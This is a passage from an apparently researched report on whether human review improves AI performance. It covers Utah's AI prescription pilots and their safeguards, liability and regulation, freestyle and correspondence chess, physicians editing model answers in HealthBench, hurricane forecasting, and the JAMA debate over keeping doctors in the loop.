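The strength of that argument depends on what would happen without the AI. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions with no patient contact. Where that is true, the AI asks more questions than the doctor would have, but patients who would otherwise have had an appointment may lose an examination. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers a related issue, whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's later slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, list better access to records among the improvements to the pilot.

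Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, and the state has to decide whether to extend it. The state has also approved two more renewal services: Legion Health, for psychiatric medicines, and August AI, which had not started by early October.

### The first AI-issued prescriptions

In September 2026 Utah also began a pilot in which an AI can start treatment for acne. Patients send photographs of their face to an app from Nolla Health and answer questions about their health. The AI diagnoses the acne and prescribes a cream or gel. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can choose only from treatments approved in advance. The state's rules limit the pilot to adults with mild or moderate acne who aren't pregnant or breastfeeding, and they don't allow pills.

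A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI is to issue prescriptions by itself, and physicians will review them afterward each day. After that stage, physicians will review a sample each week. The state describes a stricter process, in which two physicians approve each early prescription and at least 95% agreement is required before the AI can move to the next stage.

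Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. The pilot itself is too new to have published results. Acne is a sensible condition to start with, because a poor choice of cream rarely does lasting damage and the patient can see whether it works.

### What the safeguards can catch

All these systems have much the same design. Each does one narrow task, uses a threshold that favors caution, and refers uncertain cases to a person. Clinicians check every result at first and later only a sample. This role separation works only if the AI can identify which cases are uncertain, because it will not refer a case when it is confident in a wrong answer.

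The early checks are good at finding common mistakes and poor at finding rare ones. Suppose that one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous. The chance that the first 250 reviews include at least one such case is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

After 1,250 reviews, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous renewal rises to 71%. If the service issues 1,000 renewals a month and physicians review 5% of them, about 12 patients a year would receive a dangerous renewal, and the reviewers would have a 45% chance of seeing at least one. Reviewers could do better by concentrating on riskier drugs and patients instead of sampling at random. Utah also relies on complaints, pharmacists and mandatory reports of harm, which can reveal mistakes that a sample misses.

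Testing an AI by its agreement with physicians also counts every departure from them as an error, so it could never show that the AI was better than the physicians who check it. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health's AI to agree with physicians in more than 98% of its first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals. The state's slides report that reviewers agreed with Doctronic about as often as they agreed with each other, and if so, many physicians would fail Legion's test too.

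The eye and X-ray studies avoided this by using a reference standard more reliable than an ordinary clinician. But they had no condition in which a clinician reviewed the AI's results and could change them. Regulators have mostly let these systems work alone because they were accurate enough and saved time or reached more patients. Regulators did not require proof that a clinician's review makes the results worse, an effect that many of the trials with doctors and chatbots suggest.

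### Who is liable

When a doctor makes the final decision, a harmed patient can usually sue the doctor or the hospital, but no doctor makes that decision when an AI reports results autonomously. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses. The company behind IDx-DR has accepted liability for errors its system makes when clinics use it as intended.

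In Utah, every AI prescription goes out under the license of a physician whom the company employs, even if that physician only approved the protocol and never saw the request. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or show that they can pay claims themselves. Patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's Nolla contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

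These terms make it likely that someone can pay, but they don't settle who is at fault. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, criticized the Doctronic contract for being unclear about the company's accountability for prescribing errors. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she points out that courts have not settled the question, mostly because no one has brought it before them.

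A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it makes it easier for patients to claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence. In Britain, a patient whom DERM wrongly discharged would normally sue the hospital, which could then try to recover the money from DERM's manufacturer.

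### Who pays

American health insurance has a billing category for eye examinations that an AI performs by itself, despite a common complaint that no such category exists for any care. Since 2021 the national list of billing codes has included 92229, for retinal imaging with "autonomous analysis and report" at the point of care. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, set a national price of roughly $45 in 2022. The price covers the clinic's costs but not a physician's work, because no physician interprets the images.

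The examinations are still uncommon, even though they have a billing code. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched a large database of American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only about 15,000 for this code, although more than 30 million people in the country have diabetes.

The complaint is fairer when applied to treatment. Doctronic charges patients $4 for each prescription renewal, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Prices this low may matter more to patients than insurance coverage. In Europe and Britain, hospitals usually buy systems such as ChestLink and DERM from their own budgets, so the savings in doctors' time have to cover the cost.

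### What the rules require

In the US, the FDA regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, but only if the clinician can independently check the basis for its advice. An AI whose result nobody reviews can't meet that condition. States separately decide who may practice medicine and write prescriptions.

Utah can suspend only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot started. The pilots therefore depend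 partly on the FDA's decision not to intervene, which could change under a new administration or after a serious accident.

The European Union requires an independent body to certify diagnostic software, with stricter checks where a mistake could do more harm. Its AI Act will also require that people be able to monitor and stop high-risk systems, including many medical ones, but it will not require a clinician to approve each result. European data protection law also restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and involve no human, though a patient's explicit consent can permit them.

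Britain has its own device regulations, and hospitals must also assess the safety of software before they use it. British rules on medical radiation require a qualified person to ensure that every X-ray gets a clinical evaluation, which is an obstacle to unreviewed reports like ChestLink's. No such rule applies to photographs of skin, which helps explain why DERM could report results without review before X-ray software could.

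No regulator appears to have authorized a general-purpose language model to diagnose or treat patients without review. Utah has come closest, but its agreements limit Doctronic to renewing prescriptions for listed drugs and Nolla to choosing among acne creams and gels. Under the terms of both agreements, Utah is not endorsing or approving the company's AI. A company that wanted to offer a chatbot as a doctor could not cite either agreement as evidence that a regulator had found such a chatbot safe.

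## How the human contribution changes as AI improves

Most of the studies described so far measured people and AI once, with whatever system was available. The 2024 meta-analysis gave averages by year, but each year's experiments used different tasks. Chess, written medical advice and hurricane forecasting show change more clearly, because researchers or record-keepers measured the same task again after the AI had improved.

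### Freestyle chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later he introduced a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. This grew into freestyle chess, which allows any combination of people and chess programs (engines). Players call a human-engine team a centaur.

The most famous result comes from the first big freestyle chess tournament, in June 2005. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating a Russian grandmaster's team in the final. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the field included the powerful Hydra machines and grandmasters rated about 1,000 points above the two amateurs.

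The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, analyzed different ones separately, and compared the engines' evaluations. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge. In one game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, and later rejected a move that almost all the engines preferred.

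This is a good account of how people could help, but one tournament win is weak evidence that teams were generally better. Arno Nickel (2014), who directed later freestyle events, writes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the results of the 2005–2008 tournaments favored teams, especially when players knew their opponents in advance and could prepare.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* evaluates the quality of moves rather than results. It used Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to judge 850 performances from those tournaments and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but the teams' average error was slightly larger than the engines'. Perhaps teams found the best move more often but also made a few larger mistakes.

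### How the teams lost their lead

The 2014 tournament provides a direct comparison, because some entrants let an engine play without help. Nickel reported the games between teams and lone engines after 18 of the 29 rounds:

| Engine playing alone | Games | Team won | Drawn | Engine won | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
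| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The teams were slightly ahead, with 24 wins to 13, but they had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. If their results with White and Black count equally, their score falls to about 54%. Two equally strong sides would also produce a split of wins at least this uneven about one time in ten.

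In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, the human-AI teams scored evenly against Cryptic, a private chess engine running on unusually powerful computers. The teams' entire lead over the engines therefore came from games against the other engines, and better hardware for those engines might have eliminated it. A team still won the tournament, with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

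People also introduced mistakes that an engine would not make. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Molina (2014) lists games that players spoiled by slipping with the mouse or entering the wrong move. Such accidents matter more as the rest of the play improves, because fewer other mistakes remain to decide a game.

By 2017 the teams' lead had disappeared. An engine called Zor won that year's main freestyle event, and the best team came third. After about 20 rounds, Zor had 11.5 points and the best teams had 11, according to a participant's tally posted by Ozymandias in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. About 89% of games were draws.

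A half-point difference is too small to support the common claim that engines had overtaken the best teams in this period. Ozymandias, in *$20,000 ICUC*, thought teams still played slightly better but called the gap negligible. Another participant in the same discussion, Thomas Zipproth, wrote that with so many draws, human mistakes would soon decide the results.

The engines that played "alone" also depended on their owners, who prepared collections of opening moves, called books. Zipproth attributed most of the decisive games to errors in these books or to weak opponents. Part of the human contribution had moved from choosing moves during the game to preparing for it.

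### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. If people could still add something to an engine's play, they would have the most time to do it in this form of chess.

Wins have nearly disappeared at the top of correspondence chess. Hans Berliner won the 5th world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with only two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error (Edwards, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*). *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins in the next final, which ended in August 2025. All 10 wins came because one player had died, and the ten players who received them shared the title.

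These records show that the leading players can rarely beat each other. No engine took part without a person, so the records don't show that the players add nothing. A team better than a lone engine could still draw every game against other teams.

Edwards gives examples of what a person could once add. In a 2017 game, he played a move that engines had missed because it seemed to lose a piece unless they searched deeply. In the world final, he planned a maneuver lasting dozens of moves, which he thought the engines could not find, but the game ended in a draw. According to a cover story in American Chess Magazine (2023), the best correspondence players still don't let computers choose their moves. These accounts come from very strong players, but they would be stronger evidence if those players were still winning.

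*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) suggests that human-style moves could in principle still help a superhuman chess engine. It simulated a team of Leela, a superhuman engine, and Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, and found considerable potential for the pair to do better than either alone. To do so, the team must know when to use the weaker player's move. Shoresh trained a network to make that choice, and it chose better than a chess expert. If this holds for teams with real players, a program may also be better than a person at deciding when to use the human's move.

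Draws also limit what any new tournament could show about the human contribution. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most participants believe, a strong engine already gets the best result available against a careful opponent, so people could improve its moves without changing the score. Similarly, an AI scores 97% on the diagnostic vignettes, which leaves people little room to raise the score.

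### Physicians editing AI answers

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians could improve the answers of two successive generations of models. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that needs a reply. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria for each conversation, such as whether the reply advises emergency care or asks about a missing symptom. Replies earn points for good features and lose them for harmful or misleading ones. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checked each reply against the criteria.

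For the experiment, some physicians wrote the best reply they could without AI, though they could search the web. Others saw replies from OpenAI's models and could edit them or write something new. One group saw replies from GPT-4o and o1-preview, the company's models from August and September 2024. Another saw replies from o3 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The average scores were approximately:

| Models | AI alone | Physicians who saw the AI's replies |
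|---|---|---|
| August–September 2024 | 28% | 31% |
| April 2025 | 49% | 48% |

Physicians without AI scored about 13%. Both groups with AI scored much higher than that (augmentation), but only the first also outscored the AI alone (complementarity). The difference between 49% and 48% is too small to show that editing the newer replies made them worse.

The newer models' replies still missed about half of the available points, so the physicians had far more to add than a reviewer who has almost no mistakes left to fix. But they didn't add it in a way that raised the total.

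The physicians didn't see the scoring criteria while they wrote, and doctors don't normally write long chat replies. They may have cut details that the criteria rewarded, or added sensible advice that earned no points. GPT-4.1 also graded its own replies and those that physicians had based on them. The experiment is better evidence of how the value of editing changed between the two generations of models than of how good the physicians were.

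It also covers only two points in time, about seven months apart, and both generations of models are now old. Newer models might leave even less for physicians to improve, or a better editing tool might help physicians find what is missing.

### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center produce the official American hurricane forecast and can consult many computer models. The forecast is therefore the work of a human-AI team, and the models can be scored separately. Unlike the bail studies, these comparisons have no missing outcomes.

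Google DeepMind's model forecast hurricane tracks most accurately in the Atlantic in 2025, and the official forecast came second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The official forecasters still beat the main formula for combining older models. In the eastern Pacific that year, DeepMind's model beat both the official forecast and the combining formulas at two to five days ahead, as The Weather Network reports in *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes*.

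In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry gives figures for the 2026 season up to September 6. DeepMind beat the official track forecast by up to 30% at five days across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, but it did only about as well on storm strength. A formula that combines several models and corrects their usual biases forecast strength best. These results are partial, and the center normally publishes its full assessment of a season the following year.

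In 2025 forecasters had good reason to be cautious about DeepMind's model, because they couldn't yet know how much weight to give it. By 2026 they had a season's results, but the official forecast was still less accurate than the model's.

Some of the gap is deliberate. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, and officials who must decide whether to evacuate a coast can't act on every swing. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually, and Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so.

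Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, is a good example. DeepMind's predictions had the smallest average track error, but they jumped around before settling on the shift to the east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had found the track faster and with steadier timing. A model can have the smallest error averaged over every forecast and still do worse at predicting where the storm would be at its closest approach, which mattered most to people in Hawaii.

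Keeping the forecast steady is useful, but it may not require a person. A simple program could average each new DeepMind forecast with earlier ones for the same hour. Comparing that smoothed forecast with the official one would show how much forecasters add beyond smoothing. Forecasters also interpret the forecast for the people who must act on it, and track error doesn't measure this.

### Whether the path is general

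The Algorithmic Bridge quotes a four-phase scheme in which an AI is first worse than people, then about as good, then better than any person but still improved by human help, and finally so good that human involvement can only make the results worse. Some progression through these phases is to be expected, because a reviewer must become more selective to help a more accurate AI.

The cases fit the scheme only roughly. In chess, about 20 years passed between Deep Blue's victory and the tournament in which teams no longer had a lead. In HealthBench, the benefit of editing disappeared in seven months. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom avturchin (2018) quotes in *Gwern about centaurs*, wrote that teams had an advantage for barely a decade in chess and for at most a year in the board game Go. The chess claim roughly fits the records. He estimated the Go figure mainly from how quickly the programs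 improved.

A commenter replied that games with limited options and no hidden information are a poor guide to other human work. Gwern answered that people who had used chess to predict lasting human-AI partnerships should accept the same comparison when it contradicts their prediction. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't answer the objection. In medicine, unlike in chess, the human may have information that the AI lacks.

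Even in chess, though, Cramton and Stephen had information that their engines lacked. They noticed that their opponent had started to take minutes over each move, and inferred that he was not fully prepared for their opening. Much about hurricanes can't be observed by anyone either, yet AI alone has still pulled ahead in forecasting their tracks. People with private information can help, but only if they have enough of it and use it well.

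Progress is also uneven within a single job. The DeepMind model clearly beat people at forecasting the storms' tracks but only matched them at forecasting the same storms' strength. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of AI research tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32. A hospital or company could therefore find that a human-AI team is useful for one part of a task and harmful for another.

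Lists of what people still do better than AI go out of date quickly. One example in the paper by Margondai and colleagues is GAIA, a set of questions designed to be simple for people but hard for AI. When it came out in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, but AI agents have since improved substantially.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that the human contribution can shift to different work as engines improve, rather than disappear. Early on, players supplied the strategy while engines checked the tactics. Later, skill in running several engines could make up for weaker chess. Nickel's 2014 list of useful human jobs included managing the clock, deciding which positions needed deeper analysis, and choosing between moves that the engines rated equally.

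When people move to a new role as AI improves, the move may only be temporary, since programs can take over that role too. Margondai and colleagues expect people to shift toward specifying tasks and checking results, but they find this shift in experiments and hardly at all in data on actual jobs. Checking is also a poor role for people who are worse than the AI at telling right answers from wrong ones.

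### One more check and human work as a whole

The marginal value of a human check is the difference it makes when everything else stays the same. Measured by accuracy, this is the team's score minus the AI's score. The total value of human work is what would be lost if people stopped doing all of it, including collecting the facts, building the system and deciding what counts as a good result.

In HealthBench, physicians who edited the April 2025 replies did not measurably improve them, so the marginal value of their editing was about zero. But other physicians had written the criteria that defined a good reply, and without that work OpenAI could not have measured whether the models were improving.

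Hurricane forecasters may also have contributed more to track accuracy by helping to develop an AI model than by adjusting the official track after seeing its output. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that experts from the National Hurricane Center worked with its researchers on the model, and that the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones.

Studies in which doctors fail to improve an AI's answers usually test only one step of the doctors' work, so they don't show that a hospital could do without doctors. But although doctors are important to the whole system, having one review every answer is justified only if the benefit outweighs the harm from right answers the review makes wrong and the loss of time the doctor could have spent on something else.

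Some human work also has value that doesn't depend on beating a machine. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* reports that more people play chess than ever and that the human world championship draws larger audiences. TechSpot reports that Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player, has shifted toward faster games and randomized starting positions, where memorized engine analysis helps less. But chess fans want to see what people can do, while someone with a suspicious scan mostly wants the right answer. The popularity of chess therefore doesn't help much in deciding who should read the scan.

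## The argument over keeping doctors in the loop

In August 2026 *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They think it probably will, at least for the parts of medicine that consist of thinking rather than physical procedures. They disagree with Robert Wachter, whose book *A Giant Leap* ranks care from physicians with AI highest and AI-only care as medicine's "economy class".

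Their argument has three premises:

- Language models already match or outperform physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
- Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having physicians correct its errors makes results worse.
- The gap will widen, because AI is improving and physicians who rely on it may lose skill.

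They forecast that by 2030 autonomous AI will "likely be ready" for such tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows". The prediction about "some" workflows is easy to meet, since IDx-DR has screened for diabetic eye disease without review since 2018. Readiness in many workflows would be a real change, but they say only that it may happen.

Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual clinic that his son Neal co-founded and runs. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a follow-up essay from Khosla Ventures, discloses that doctors supervise Curai's AI, so the Khoslas would gain if regulators let it work without that supervision. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. Physicians' organizations also have an interest, since their members earn their living from the work in question.

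### Is AI already better at the five tasks?

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several of the studies that the article relies on:

| Task | AI | Physicians | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a medical history in 159 simulated consultations | 85% rated favorably | 50% | Typed chats with actors |
| Ranking the right diagnosis first in complex published cases | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 cases | Different sets of cases |
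| Diagnosing 56 difficult cases | Right about four times as often | – | Physicians had no colleagues, books or internet |
| Reaching the best insulin dose | 15 days (median) | Over 56 days | 16 patients per group |

The 15.9% figure appears to come from the AMIE study by McDuff and colleagues, which also had 20 internists and 302 cases. It appears to be the internists' score before they could look anything up. Physicians with search ranked the right diagnosis first in 24.3% of cases, which would still leave the AI, OpenAI's o3, far ahead.

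Newer results are similar. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that the company's new system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

But doctors are wrong less often in ordinary practice than on difficult cases. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate of 12 million misdiagnoses a year in the US, which corresponds to an error rate of about 5% in outpatient care, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* The true rate may be higher, because many errors go undetected. Still, an AI that beats doctors by 40 points on diagnostic puzzles can't have nearly as large a lead in a clinic where doctors are right most of the time.

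The insulin trial is the only one in the table with real patients. The AI may have done better largely because it could adjust doses more often than a clinic could, an advantage that doesn't require better judgment.

Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They also mention a few recent studies in which physicians did as well as AI or better, for example in diagnosing an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. There is strong evidence that AI is better than physicians at making a diagnosis from facts already gathered, but much less evidence that it is better at managing a patient's illness over months or years.

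A reader commenting under Prasad's post argues that human experts had already checked the facts in these studies. The reader cites an experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in clinical material, and models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of outputs. Real medical records contain many such mistakes. But doctors also copy errors from old records, so a fair test would give doctors and models the same flawed record.

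### Does a physician's review make a better AI worse?

The article bases this premise mainly on the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments and the 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, and both support it as a claim about averages. But results in the meta-analysis varied so much that teams would still beat a stronger AI in roughly a third of cases, so the article's claim that human-AI hybrids "actually degrade performance" is too general.

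Emanuel argues in Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The arithmetic supports this. To improve on that AI, the share of its mistakes that doctors fix would have to be more than 999 times the share of its right answers that they spoil. But o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in only 60% of the cases in the table, and at that accuracy the first share only has to be more than 1.5 times the second. A physician who fixed 15% of o3's mistakes and spoiled 5% of its right answers would raise accuracy to 63%. Physicians might not manage even that on such hard cases, but the AI's lead over them doesn't prove that they can't.

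The article blames algorithm aversion, which its authors say appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. Other studies, such as the mammography experiment with false suggestions, found that doctors trusted advice too much. A doctor who accepts every AI answer can't make the results less accurate, but adds only cost and delay. Accuracy falls when doctors override correct answers, so a hospital needs to know whether its doctors trust the AI too little or too much before choosing a remedy.

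### Do physicians lose skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. After the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths, they used it on some days and not on others.

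Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It counted only polyps of at least 5 millimeters, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

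| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss or gain of skill after the AI was removed. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could have been from 24% lower to 12% higher than before, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. Doctors who use AI on some days may look less carefully on the others, then recover once the AI is gone.

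Even with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. Something besides lost skill may have lowered detection in the second period. Poland had suspended its national screening program, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

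Other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. That study prompted a commentary titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with AI later performed better without it than conventionally trained doctors, but the study included only six doctors.

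Loss of skill is not yet an established effect, and results from colonoscopy are weak evidence on whether doctors who use chatbots become worse at diagnosis. AI could pull further ahead of physicians even if they lose no skill, because AI is improving.

If doctors' skills fade with disuse, giving whole tasks to AI would probably erode them faster than having doctors review the AI's work. Emanuel himself told Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power outages and cyberattacks.

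### Wachter and the doorman

Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform doctors on "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He also expects that AI will eventually learn to pick out the important facts from a messy real case. His main objection is that physicians do much more than diagnose and select treatments, and that patients will probably continue to value that other work.

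He compares physicians to hotel doormen, because a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover that he did more than open the door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors' mistakes do. They note that doctors prescribe drugs considered inappropriate for older people to between 15% and 35% of seniors living outside institutions. This shows that care could be much better, but it doesn't show that AI alone would avoid these mistakes without making others.

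A doctor or nurse could comfort a patient, explain the options and learn what the patient wants without having the power to overrule a diagnosis, though both sides tend to assume that human care and human control of decisions go together. Prasad similarly argues that the person consoling a cancer patient doesn't have to be an oncologist. After his own treatment, the physician and ethicist John Lantos wrote that chatbots had been better than his doctors at understanding what was going on, and he expects physicians to become medicine's technicians. Even Wachter, in KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), discusses why the relationship between doctor and patient may be easier to replace than physicians believe.

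### Ranji and the history of quality measurement

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji compares studies of AI to decades of attempts to improve hospitals by measuring them. Hospitals often measured processes, such as whether doctors followed a guideline, because outcomes were harder to measure, and some of these processes turned out to have little effect on patients' health. Ranji thinks studies of AI may repeat this mistake by scoring diagnoses and test choices, mostly for simulated patients.

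His example is the Kenyan trial of an AI safety net, in which clinicians' notes and plans improved but treatment failures didn't clearly fall. But that trial tested clinicians working with AI, so it doesn't support hybrid care any more than it supports AI alone.

Emanuel largely accepts that studies in real clinics are needed. He told Southwick that unsettled rules on regulation, liability and payment are holding them back. He and Baker-Butler also cite the virtual urgent care study by Zeltzer and colleagues, which involved real patients, but nobody knows how many of its physicians read the AI's advice.

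### The American Medical Association

The American Medical Association (AMA) objects on both evidence and principle. John Whyte, its chief executive, complained that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that the Oxford chatbot trial contradicted the article (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*). The first complaint conflates whether a study was simulated with whether it was blinded. In the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, for example, the researchers randomly assigned physicians and the graders didn't know whose answers they were marking, but the trial's weakness is that it had no patients.

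Some of the opposition is a matter of principle and would remain even if the studies were better. At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. A few days after the *JAMA* article appeared, the association released a framework that keeps physicians central to care. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), Whyte asked whether people with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many probably wouldn't today, but they might change their minds if they learned that the model missed fewer heart attacks than doctors do.

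Most physicians seem to agree with the AMA. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted the final say over AI's recommendations. The survey helps predict how hospitals will react, but it isn't evidence that giving physicians the final say improves care.

Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant in intensive care, offers a more specific defense in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026). She says that more than once, scans and scores showed no change in a patient, but she sensed something was wrong, acted on it and changed the outcome. Someone at the bedside may well notice things that never reach the data. But to know how useful such instincts are, we would also need to count the times they were wrong, which are easier to forget.

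### The comparison with driverless cars

Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare keeping physicians in the loop with letting people drive cars with automatic safety features. They say such cars kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. That figure is uncertain because Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so measuring a difference in deaths takes an enormous number of driverless miles.

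The comparison is useful as a reminder that human control can cost lives. But driving differs from medicine in ways that matter here:

- A driverless car collects its own information through cameras and other sensors, while a medical AI often depends on what a patient mentions or a clinician writes down.
- A crash is usually obvious at once. A missed cancer may not be discovered for years, so a medical AI's mistakes are much harder to count.
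- A driver may have a second to take over from the car. A doctor often has time to order another test or ask a colleague.

Waymo also started in limited areas and kept safety drivers behind the wheel for years before removing them. Wachter uses the same company as a model of building trust in stages. The history of driverless cars therefore supports both eventual autonomy and caution in getting there.

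### What the two sides disagree about

Wachter and the *JAMA* article disagree little about current accuracy. They differ more over how well the results will carry over to ordinary clinics, a question that better trials could answer. The forecast for 2030 also depends on a guess about how fast AI and the rules governing it will change.

Some of the dispute is about what medical care is for. If its purpose is only to get the diagnosis and treatment right, a less accurate arrangement needs a strong justification. But some people might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy if they think care also includes having a responsible person who knows the patient. To judge that trade, they need to know how large the loss is, which Whyte's remark that medicine is "an art" doesn't help establish.

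### From a worse team to a policy

A trial that finds physicians with AI do worse than AI alone has tested only one arrangement, with particular physicians, software and rules about who decides. Other teams might do better. Physicians using GPT-4 came much closer to the model's own score after researchers rebuilt the software. In the chest X-ray experiment, the success of the combining formula showed that radiologists had something to add, although the usual way of working didn't use it.

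The possibility that doctors and AI could work better together also doesn't justify keeping an arrangement that works badly. Someone still has to design a better one and show that it works, which has proved difficult.

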